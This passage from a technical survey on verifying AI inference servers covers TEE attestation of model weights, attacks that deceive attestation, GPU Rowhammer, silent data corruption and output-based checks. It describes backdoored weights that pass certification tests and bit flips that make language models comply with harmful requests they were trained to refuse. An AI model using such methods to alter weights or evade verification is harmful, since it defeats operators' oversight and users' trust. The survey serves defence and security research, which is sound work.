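
1 − (7/8)ⁿ

or about 93% after 20 checks. A server that cheats on only a few requests would be harder to catch.

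Different hardware can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the TEE has to allow a small margin of error. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, this margin was large enough to hide deliberate changes to the results. They recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking inference. But many services use 16 bits or fewer, and moving to 32 would at least double the memory needed for the weights.

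AFTUNE also finds problems only after the user has received an answer, so a failed check could trigger the server's withdrawal but couldn't stop the first bad answers.

### Certifying properties of secret weights

In all these systems, a user who can't see the weights learns only that they match a hash the developer supplied. Imamura proposes attaching test results to that hash. An open-source auditing program would run inside a TEE, load the secret weights and test them, for example on how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in text. The TEE would then sign a certificate containing the hash, the test settings and the score.

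When a user later connects to an inference server, the server reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. If this matches the hash on the certificate, the user knows that these are the weights that received the score. The developer doesn't have to reveal the weights, and one certificate works for every server that runs the same model.

Imamura hasn't yet tested this with a model. The prototype checks a Python script for security problems inside an Intel SGX enclave, a smaller type of TEE, and the paper reports no timings. Testing a large model would need a TEE that includes GPUs.

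A developer could also run many tests and publish only the best results. Imamura therefore recommends that users decide in advance which tests and settings they require. Another risk is that the developer trains the model to do well on a known test.

A good score also can't rule out a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. A test is unlikely to include the trigger by chance. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". But people can at least read code, while nobody can review a trillion learned numbers in the same way. The trusted part of the researchers' system, a relay for AI requests, is only 851 lines long. When they planted ten faults in it, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

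AFTUNE can detect some backdoors that a provider adds during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues used two known methods to alter four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and checking those layers showed large differences from the correct results. But AFTUNE starts from the published hash of the original model, so every check would pass if the backdoor was already there when the provider published that hash.

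## Attack studies: how attestation can be deceived

A signed hash of a model's weights is useful only if the signature is genuine, the evidence comes from the server that will handle the request, and the measurements cover everything that affects how the server behaves. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers demonstrated attacks that violate each of these conditions, on commercial processors and in software built for confidential AI services.

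### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Most internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). They open with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity to the client and the two agree on secret keys for encrypting everything they send afterwards. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence, so the client also learns what software the server is running. An early design, *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), put this evidence in the server's certificate so that developers didn't have to change their TLS software.

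In a relay attack, an attacker diverts a user's connection to a machine running unapproved software. That machine can't produce evidence that would pass the check, but it can request evidence from a genuine server and pass it on. The signature is valid and the measurements match. If nothing in the evidence identifies the user's connection, the user's software accepts the evidence and sends the prompt to the attacker.

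To prevent it, the evidence has to include a value that belongs to one connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed seven choices for this value:

- a nonce in the client's first TLS message
- a separate nonce for attestation
- an "early exporter", which both sides calculate from the client's first message
- the server's public key
- three combinations of the last three

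They described each version to ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The property they tested was

for all ev, x and y: if Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y), then x = y

Here ev is the evidence, x is the secret key on the client's side of the connection, and y is the key held by the server that produced the evidence. If x and y can differ, a client can accept evidence from one machine while sharing its keys with another, and none of the seven choices ruled this out.

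Some of these attacks are much harder than others. If the evidence contains only the client's nonce, the attacker can forward that nonce to a genuine server. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a public vulnerability record, lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit instructions that a processor runs speculatively) as ways to extract the private key. Sardar and colleagues add that the key could leak through a bug, or from another system that supplies it when the server starts.

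The public-key result therefore lets an attacker impersonate an attested server only if the TLS key has leaked. Attestation then no longer shows which machine is at the other end of the connection. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026) propose protecting the key with SVSM, a more privileged layer inside the confidential virtual machine. Apple's extension of Private Cloud Compute similarly keeps attested keys in a separate virtual machine.

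### Affected systems and the work on a standard

The researchers found the weakness in Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group), and an AI system from Meta. SC Media identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp.

The first vendor heard about the problem in October 2025. The public record followed in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, and Cocos AI had no patch then. Cocos AI's developers acknowledged in *TLS and TEEs* that their attestation evidence was not properly tied to the connection. Oina and Miladinovic later announced in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* a redesign that ties the evidence to the keys used during the handshake.

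Other developers responded at different speeds. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, report that the consortium archived its prototype in July and that another vendor, Privasys, switched to a different method in September. They considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable that month. They also list two critical flaws in Cocos AI, published in August. In one, the verifier could accept AMD evidence in which the field that should identify the connection was empty, a flaw that a better protocol would not fix unless the verifier also compared that field with the connection.

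The IETF has formed a working group called SEAT to write a standard for attested TLS. According to the charter in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the standard may extend TLS but not change its existing messages, and the group will work with researchers on formal analysis while writing the specification.

Members disagree about when the server should send its evidence. In slides from the IETF (2026), Sardar and others propose sending it after the handshake. TLS encrypts prompts with keys that the two sides calculate only near the end of the handshake. They argue that evidence sent earlier may be impossible to tie to those keys. They also argue that a long connection needs repeated attestation anyway, so a check during the handshake only adds complexity.

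In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS)*, Reddy.K, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) still include a check during the handshake. They revised their draft in August, shortly after the withdrawal of an earlier draft that Sardar and colleagues had shown to be vulnerable. The critics object that the new draft's evidence contains no secret shared by the client and the server.

Attesting after the handshake creates a different risk, because the encrypted connection is already open. At a meeting recorded in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation has succeeded. A chat application that did this could send the user's prompt to a server that then fails attestation.

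A further proposal, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), ties the evidence to the server's half of the key exchange. The server picks a secret number y for each connection and sends Y = gʸ, and the evidence contains

b = H(server role, group, Y)

where "group" identifies the type of key exchange. An attacker can copy Y, but can't calculate the connection's keys without y. The method therefore depends on y staying secret, and on the server attesting only values from its own live connections.

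### Fabricked: a host that misconfigures the processor

A relay attack uses real evidence. Other attacks make a processor sign false evidence, or leave a virtual machine's memory unprotected after the verifier has accepted the evidence.

AMD's confidential virtual machines depend on a table in main memory that controls access to each page. A small security processor sets up the table when the server starts. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that altered motherboard firmware could misroute data inside the chip so that the security processor's entries never reached the table. The chip still reported a successful start, but the table no longer kept the hypervisor out.

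The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, but not physical access or any code inside the virtual machine. A cloud company has this control, and so would an outsider who broke deeply enough into the host. AMD's security model is supposed to protect against both, because it treats that firmware as untrusted.

The researchers forged attestation reports, which would let a malicious virtual machine pass as an approved one and collect a model's decryption key. They also turned on debugging for a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which exposed its memory to the host. On an inference server, that memory would include prompts and weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and that the researchers confirmed it on Zen 5, then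 AMD's newest generation of EPYC server processors.

AMD accepted this as a vulnerability. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates it 5.9 out of 10 and lists firmware fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers.

An operator could also check for altered motherboard firmware directly. AMD's report doesn't cover this firmware, but a separate security chip on the server can measure it, and Apple includes host firmware in its checks for similar reasons. Measuring the firmware protects a customer against an intruder at the cloud company, but not against the company itself if it also controls the measurements.

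### A signing secret extracted by software

AMD's older processors signed attestation reports with one fixed key per chip. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) showed that attackers could extract these keys, and concluded that firmware fixes were not enough because someone who had already copied a key could keep using it after the update. According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), this weakness is why AMD's SEV-SNP introduced keys that depend on the firmware version.

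The new keys come from a chain of hashes. In simplified form, if R is a secret built into the chip and v is the firmware's security version, from 0 to 255, the key is derived from

K(v) = H(H(…H(R)…)), with 255 − v hashes

Version 28 uses 227 hashes and version 29 uses 226. An attacker who breaks into version 28 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 27, but can't undo a hash to reach version 29. A verifier can therefore reject version 28 and still trust version 29 on the same chip.

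In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained R itself on EPYC Milan, the Zen 3 generation and the first to support SEV-SNP. With R, an attacker can calculate the value for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released, and forge reports for any of them. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but no physical access.

One of the two flaws is in code that cannot be changed after the chip is made. AMD acknowledged that flaw and issued a security brief. AMD's earlier defence was to raise the firmware's security version, which works as long as R stays secret. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check that blocks the attack's first step.

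The secret R differs from chip to chip, so an attacker has to repeat the extraction on each one. A forged report also has to carry the identity of the chip the secret came from, so a verifier can block reports with that identity.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Confidential virtual machines encrypt the data they keep in memory, but the encrypted data still travels along a bus between the processor and the memory modules. Someone with physical access can interfere with the modules or put a device called an interposer between them and the processor. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 exploited this:

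- BadRAM made a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses led to the same place. AMD answered with firmware that checks the memory at startup. Sardar and colleagues list AMD's severity rating as 5.3.
- Battering RAM used an interposer to create a similar overlap between addresses.
- WireTap used an interposer to observe traffic on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.
- TEE.fail extended this kind of observation to DDR5, which current servers use.

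Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. The processor encrypts data with a fixed key and the memory address, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text:

C = E(key, address, data)

An observer who sees the ciphertext C repeat knows that the data has repeated, and many such observations can reveal a secret. Including a value in the encryption that changes with every write would hide the repetition. Intel once sold a smaller type of TEE that did this, but discontinued it partly because of the slowdown. Because the encryption is built into the processor, Sakurai expects no robust hardware fix soon.

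Earlier work put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000, but the TEE.fail device costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech used it to extract keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. The attack worked on Intel TDX and on AMD SEV-SNP, even with a newer AMD feature meant to hide encrypted text from the hypervisor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and describes a forged TDX quote that contained nonsensical measurements but still received Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate".

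TEE.fail also undermines GPU attestation. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could use the extracted keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without any TEE protection. The verifier relies on attested CPU-side software to link a GPU to the user's work. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report could therefore present a genuine report from a GPU that never handles the user's data.

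Intel and AMD both exclude attacks that use an interposer on the memory bus from their threat models. Neither gave TEE.fail a CVE number, the standard identifier for a vulnerability, and AMD planned no firmware update. The missing severity score therefore reflects the vendors' policy and is little indication of the possible damage. Sardar and colleagues compare scores across these studies to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, but the comparison can't establish this because it counts TEE.fail as "None".

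The vendors' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, where an intruder would have to install a device unnoticed. But if the verifier accepts any genuine chip, an attacker can buy a processor of the same type, extract its key at home and forge reports from there, which guards at the data centre can't prevent.

In Sakurai's remedy, the operator signs a certificate for each of its own processors, based on the chip's unique identity. The verifier performs its usual checks, then confirms that the chip in the report appears on one of the operator's certificates. A key stolen from another machine fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to that machine's chip. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds for both Intel TEEs tested. The remedy doesn't protect against the operator's own staff or an attacker who extracts a key inside the data centre.

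Intel offers a similar scheme, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its processors. AMD lets cloud companies sign reports with keys assigned to them. Apple's ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in Private Cloud Compute could serve the same purpose.

### State that no measurement covers

An attacker may not need to forge anything if the server reads unmeasured data. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes such a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute (CVE-2026-20685).

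Apple's servers had a flaw in the first program that runs when they boot. This program downloads the server's software in signed bundles, unpacks it and installs it. A malicious archive could make the program write files outside the intended folder, with full administrator rights. The program runs before the services that enforce the server's normal protections, and the files it had written were still there when those services started.

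To use the flaw, the attacker had to influence the configuration the server received at startup, which an ordinary user could not do by sending a prompt. Two checks might have stopped the attack, but in Apple's published source code one was an empty function, and the other, a hash of each bundle, was optional. The researcher used the flaw to redirect data about the server's inference work to an outside machine.

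In the attestation fields that the researcher could inspect, a poisoned server looked the same as a clean one. The approved programs were all present and unaltered, but files that those programs later read were different. The researcher demonstrated this in Apple's research environment, which boots a genuine server image in a virtual machine, and not on servers that handle users' requests. A production server's evidence could contain fields that the research environment lacks. Apple has since fixed the flaw, and the researcher received a $150,000 award.

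Finding the bug depended on Apple publishing source code and supplying a research environment. The same flaw in a closed system could have gone unnoticed for longer, because attestation would have kept reporting the software as approved.

Measurements can also miss software that an operator believes they cover. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in Contrast, whose automatically generated policies did not detect every substituted container image. An attacker might therefore replace the serving software without causing a mismatch.

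Fleet operators can reduce these gaps by measuring startup settings as well as programs, and by making disks read-only where possible. If a server needs writable storage, it can erase that storage at each boot, before any service reads from it. Operators can test for gaps by changing each file or setting on a spare server and checking that the change either alters the evidence or has no effect on the server's behaviour.

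### Recovering after a break

The usual recovery has two parts. The manufacturer releases corrected firmware, and then verifiers stop accepting older versions. AMD's advisory on Fabricked gives a minimum for each processor generation:

| EPYC series | Firmware released | Lowest SEV-SNP version to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 (Zen 3) | 2 December 2025 | 29, with an extra flag set |
| 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 15 December 2025 | 28 |
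| 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

Version 28 is acceptable on Zen 4 but not on Zen 3, so a fleet with both needs a separate minimum version for each. The minimum also rises over time. AMD had set it at 24 on Zen 3 for an earlier flaw, CVE-2024-56161.

Attackers can keep using the old firmware until the operator raises the minimum version, but raising it too early makes healthy servers that haven't updated fail attestation. AMD published the advisory in April 2026, about four months after the main fixes, which gave operators time to update before the details became public.

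Suppose a fleet has 10,000 servers, 4,000 of them from the affected generation, and needs 8,000 to meet demand. Rejecting the old firmware at once would leave 6,000 servers, a quarter fewer than it needs. If the operator instead updates 1,000 servers at a time, and each batch takes 30 minutes to update and pass attestation, all 4,000 are back in service after two hours with no shortage. However, some vulnerable servers keep handling requests until the last batch is taken out.

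Firmware can't repair the Milan secret or the weakness behind TEE.fail, so the alternative is to revoke keys. If the operator knows which chip's key has leaked, it can block only that chip. Manufacturers can revoke a chip's certificate for everyone, but Sakurai notes that somebody must first report the compromise and the manufacturer may take time to act. An operator that certifies its own chips can withdraw a certificate immediately.

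Often nobody knows which keys have leaked, because a forged report can look identical to a genuine one. The cautious response is to distrust the whole generation. In the example, this would withdraw 4,000 servers until replacements arrived, which could take months. How quickly the servers were withdrawn would depend on how often the fleet checks them. With checks every minute, all 4,000 would be withdrawn almost at once. If servers attest only when they restart, once every 30 days, the fleet would lose about 133 a day, and the rest would continue to hold weights and prompts.

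An operator has options between trusting every chip of a generation and trusting none. It could accept only chips it owns and has kept under guard, which blocks keys extracted from hardware bought elsewhere. On Milan, an intruder who controls a host could still extract the secret from one of the fleet's own chips. The operator could also keep the older servers for models with published weights and for requests that contain nothing confidential, and release the keys to its secret models only to newer hardware.

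## Memory faults: weights that change after they are checked

A server can produce genuine evidence that covers every file and still run on altered weights, because the evidence describes the weights as they were when the server loaded them. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. The prototypes that hash a model generally hash it once, when it loads. The weights may then stay in GPU memory for weeks, and the server reads them again for every token it generates.

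Li and colleagues closed part of this gap by building the model from the same bytes they had just hashed. That doesn't help if the bytes change later. vLLM's example model, with 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each, takes up about 6.5 trillion bits of memory. If one bit flips from 0 to 1, the server still reports the approved hash.

### Why one bit can matter so much

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. In the format called FP16, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the mantissa, which gives the number's digits. An ordinary FP16 number has the value

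(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

where s is the sign bit, and E and M are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers.

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight of −0.1094. Its sign bit is 1, its exponent field E is 11 and its mantissa field M is 768, so its value is −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. E is stored in five bits as 01011. If the first of these bits flips, E becomes 11011, or 27, and the weight becomes −1.75 × 2¹², or −7168.

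| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| None | −0.1094 |
| Third mantissa bit | −0.1172 |
| Sign bit | 0.1094 |
| Lowest exponent bit | −0.0547 |
| Highest exponent bit | −7,168 |

In FP16, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Most trained weights are between −2 and 2, so they have a 0 in that position. BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

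Each output of a layer is a sum of many inputs, each multiplied by a weight. A single weight of −7,168 can affect that sum more than all the others combined, and the following layers then use the wrong result.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and if a program does this quickly enough, a bit in one of them can flip before the next refresh. This attack is called Rowhammer, and researchers first described it on ordinary computer memory in 2014.

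In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) extended Rowhammer to NVIDIA GPUs, using an RTX A6000 workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The memory appears to track up to 16 frequently read rows in each bank and refresh their neighbours early. The researchers got past this defence by reading more than 16 rows in rotation, and flipped eight bits across four banks.

They then attacked five image-recognition models with FP16 weights:

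1. The attacker's program finds a bit in its own memory that it can flip.
2. It frees that piece of memory, and the victim's program loads weights into it.
3. The attacker's program reads nearby rows until the bit flips.

Flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from about 80% to below 0.1%. Flips in the mantissa changed the accuracy of all five models by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker couldn't choose which weight to damage, but eight random attempts were enough to destroy nearly all of the models' accuracy on average.

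The attacker must run their own program on the same GPU as the model, so sending prompts is not enough. The attack also relied on a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing blocks this version of the attack because it assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine.

Error-correcting memory (ECC), which was off in these tests, would also have stopped it. ECC stores extra bits with each block of data, which let the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

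In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of GPU, again without ECC, but attacked its page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. A bit flip there gave the attacker's program access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers then changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, and model accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights were unchanged, so hashing them again would not have detected the attack.

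The researchers also copied a language model's weights and took control of the host computer. They found two cloud services that rented out vulnerable GPU types with ECC off by default.

### Getting past error correction

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger attack. With ECC off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPU models, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer tests. With so many flips, some fall in the same 16-byte block, the unit that ECC protects on these GPUs.

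The researchers could turn on ECC only on their A6000. Across four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct. They also caused one triple flip. ECC treated it as a single flip and changed a fourth bit, and the GPU counted this as a successful correction and kept running.

The detected errors came about once an hour. Each one stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets the GPU, which the researchers estimate would make a cloud server unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. That was long enough to take over the host if the host wasn't using its IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. The silent triple flip allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days.

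NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August 2026, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that a complete fix needs new hardware. According to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a bulletin for research computing centres, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets.

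These results apply less clearly to large inference servers, which mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. The GPUHammer attack caused no flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor caused none on an A30 with HBM2 or on newer GPUs with GDDR6. The Tom's Hardware article *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs tested were vulnerable to two other attacks, which failed on GDDR6X and GDDR7.

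Disturbance can also flip bits in HBM, though. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) tested four HBM2 chips in a laboratory with refresh turned off for one to four seconds, and found 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flips in disturbed memory as in idle memory. A working GPU refreshes its memory within about 32 milliseconds, so the test doesn't show that an attack on one would succeed. Newer memory also has error correction built into the chips, which could protect against single flips but also hide them from researchers.

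### How few flips change a language model

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs very few to make a model answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Coalson and colleagues found that 5 to 25 flips were enough in ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The altered models complied with 80% to 98% of the harmful requests and lost little of their ordinary ability.

Those figures are for an attacker who can flip any bit. On a real A6000 with ECC off, only two physical bit locations were usable, but the attack still achieved success rates of 69% to 91% on five models.

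A straightforward search for the right bits to flip in a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 177 days on one GPU, which the researchers reduced to about nine. They needed the model's weights for the search, but the flips they found also worked on related models, so an attacker could use a public model to prepare an attack on a company's secret version of it.

Other studies aimed to damage a model's answers in general. *SBFA* (2025) reduced accuracy to nearly zero with a single chosen bit flip. According to *TFL* (2026), the models tested were from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. *SilentStriker* (2025) used about 50 flips to make answers much worse while keeping the text fluent, which makes the damage harder to notice.

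The KV cache is also vulnerable to bit flips. Many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's instructions, and vLLM keeps one shared copy of the cached results for that text. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used software to flip single bits in this copy, in 2,400 trials with an 8-billion-parameter model. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, fewer than 1% of flips produced nonsense. The usual result was a fluent answer with small changes; in one case, "Helium" became "Oxygen" in a list of example atoms.

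The damage affected only requests that shared the altered text, and it didn't fade over thousands of later requests. Nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can alter a chosen part of the KV cache.

### Accidental faults in working fleets

Hardware can also corrupt data without an attacker. In 2021, Google's *Cores that don't count* and Meta's *Silent data corruptions at scale* drew attention to ordinary processors that returned wrong results without raising an error. More recent work, such as *LLM-PRISM* (2026), studies the same problem in GPUs that train language models.

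Meta's 2025 rate of about one fault per thousand devices is roughly a thousand times its rate for older soft errors, the random bit flips that cosmic rays can cause. At the 2025 rate, a fleet of 7,200 servers with eight GPUs each would have about 58 faulty GPUs.

Counts from training runs give another estimate. Lockwood, in *Silent data corruption*, notes that Google saw such events "every week or two", and that Meta recorded six in 54 days on about 16,000 H100 GPUs. Meta's count works out at

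16,000 × 54 × 24 / 6 ≈ 3.5 million GPU-hours per event

At the rate Meta observed, the fleet of 7,200 servers, with 57,600 GPUs, would have an event about every 60 hours. The true rate could be higher, because Meta could count only the events it noticed. The rate may also differ for inference, which puts a different load on the chips than training does.

Most memory faults are not silent. In the same training run, GPU memory faults caused 72 of the 419 unplanned interruptions, according to Lockwood. Silent corruption also occurs on AMD's chips. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the problems the company had to resolve when it began training on AMD's MI350X GPUs.

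A flipped bit in the weights can affect every request until the server reloads them, whereas a brief arithmetic error may spoil one answer. Yamamoto and Matsuura's results suggest that many users would receive a plausible answer and have no reason to report it.

Their experiment flipped one bit at a time, but real faults can be more complex. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU for a total of three million simulator-hours. The resulting errors included flips of several bits at once and similar errors across threads that run together.

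### What each defence catches

| Defence | What it catches | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flips in a block | Some triple flips, wrong arithmetic | About 6.5% of memory and 3–10% of speed on an A6000 |
| Hashing the weights again | Any change to the weights that is still there at the next check | Altered GPU code or KV cache, wrong arithmetic | GPU time for each check |
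| Checksums on matrix products | Wrong arithmetic, and altered weights if the checksum dates from loading | Errors that cancel out or look like rounding | A little extra arithmetic and memory traffic |
| Scheduled self-tests | Chips that fail often | Rare faults, altered weights | Time out of service |

Splitting or converting the weights changes their hash, so the server can take a reference hash in GPU memory right after loading and compare later hashes with it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes hashing the weights in chunks on the GPU, much as AFTUNE does.

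Suppose each GPU holds 50 gigabytes of weights and can hash 100 gigabytes per second. A check then takes half a second, so checking every ten minutes uses less than 0.1% of the GPU's time. A flipped bit would go unnoticed for five minutes on average. An attacker with full access to GPU memory could restore the original weights just before each check, so the checks should run at unpredictable times. The attacker might also alter the hashing program.

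Yamamoto and Matsuura propose checking each shared block of the KV cache whenever the server schedules a new batch of requests. This detects any single bit flip and limits the damage to one batch, with negligible slowdown.

**Checksums on matrix products.** Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a simple identity can test the results:

(1ᵀA)B = 1ᵀ(AB)

Here 1ᵀ is a row of ones, so 1ᵀA is the sum of each column of A. The left side adds up A's columns and then multiplies by B. The right side multiplies first and then adds up the columns of the result. For example, with a semicolon between rows:

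- A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]
- AB = [19 22; 43 50], and its columns add up to [62 72]
- 1ᵀA = [4 6], and [4 6] × B = [62 72]

Suppose a faulty chip calculates 47 instead of 43. The first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, which shows that it contains an error. A similar check on the rows would identify the second row, and the server could then correct the number by subtracting 4.

If A holds the model's weights, the result of the check can depend on when the server calculates 1ᵀA. Suppose a bit flip in memory changes the 3 in A to 35. If the server calculates 1ᵀA afterwards, it gets [36 6]. Both sides of the identity then use the altered weight and equal [222 264], so the check passes. If the server calculated [4 6] at loading and saved it, the left side is still [62 72] and the check fails.

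The check adds little arithmetic if the weight checksums are saved in advance. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check adds about 17 million multiplications and 34 million additions. Moving the extra data through memory may take longer than the extra arithmetic.

Floating-point rounding makes the two sides of the check differ slightly, so small errors can go undetected within the permitted margin, as they can in AFTUNE. Integer arithmetic avoids this rounding, but two errors in the same column can still cancel out. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests, on an H100, a method intended to find and correct faults that ordinary checksums cannot.

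A GPU can test itself while out of service by running a calculation with a known answer. Such tests can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one run in 100 million, a million test runs have only about a 1% chance of finding it. With Aritheia, a public testing tool from *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), each GPU evaluates its own checks, so a faulty GPU could evaluate them incorrectly.

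### Withdrawing a server before the cause is known

A flipped bit looks the same whether an attacker or a defect caused it. An A6000 GPU replaces the affected row of memory with a spare after each uncorrectable error, but each bank has only eight spares. In the GPUThor tests, the attack caused a ninth error in one bank within 18 hours, and the GPU then reported that it was defective and qualified for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. An operator who trusted that report would replace a working GPU and leave the attacker in the fleet.

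Error counts can give a warning, but they are unreliable. Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and that it included the triple flip as a successful correction.

The operator can still withdraw the server at once, because its answers are unreliable in either case. If the alarm is false, the fleet temporarily loses one server's capacity. If the operator waits for a diagnosis, users may keep receiving wrong answers, and any attacker has more time to reach the host.

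Before resetting the GPU, staff should save its error logs, a list of the programs running on it and, if possible, a copy of the altered memory to help identify the cause, since reloading the model overwrites the evidence. If the errors continue on the same GPU under different workloads, the chip is probably faulty. If they stop there and start on another GPU after it receives the same customer's program, an attack is more likely. A scheduler that automatically moves every program off a failing server could move the attacker's program to a healthy one, so on shared GPUs the operator should hold back unfamiliar programs until staff have checked the logs.

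## Detection experiments: checking a server by its outputs

A flipped bit in a GPU's memory leaves the server's startup measurements unchanged, but it may change the answers. Researchers have therefore tried to detect faulty or altered servers from their outputs. In the most common design, a trusted machine samples a server's answers, runs the approved model on the same text and compares the results. A customer can similarly compare an online service's outputs with those of a known copy of the model.

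These checks don't depend on a chip's signing key or a complete list of measured files. So they could detect some problems that attestation misses, such as faulty arithmetic, provided the trusted machine doesn't have the same problem.

### Why healthy servers disagree

Healthy servers often answer the same prompt differently, which complicates the simplest test, checking that their answers are identical. Part of the difference is deliberate, because models usually pick each token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. An operator can remove this randomness by giving both servers the same seed, the number that determines the random choices, or by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the likeliest token.

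A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter model at that setting and got 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4:

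- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) traced how the split varies with the type of GPU, the software version, the number of GPUs sharing the model, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

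These differences are usually tiny, but they can decide which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Later tokens then depend on different text, so the two answers can diverge. Most checkers avoid this by giving the server's whole answer to the trusted model instead of having it write its own. In a single pass, the trusted model computes which token it would have chosen at each position, given the text before it.

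### Making inference reproducible

One remedy is to make every server add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025 with GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch size. Cankaya puts the slowdown at about 20%, but adds that DeepSeek reported minimal overhead from similar routines for its V4 model in 2026. If the hardware and software also match, a checker can require identical outputs.

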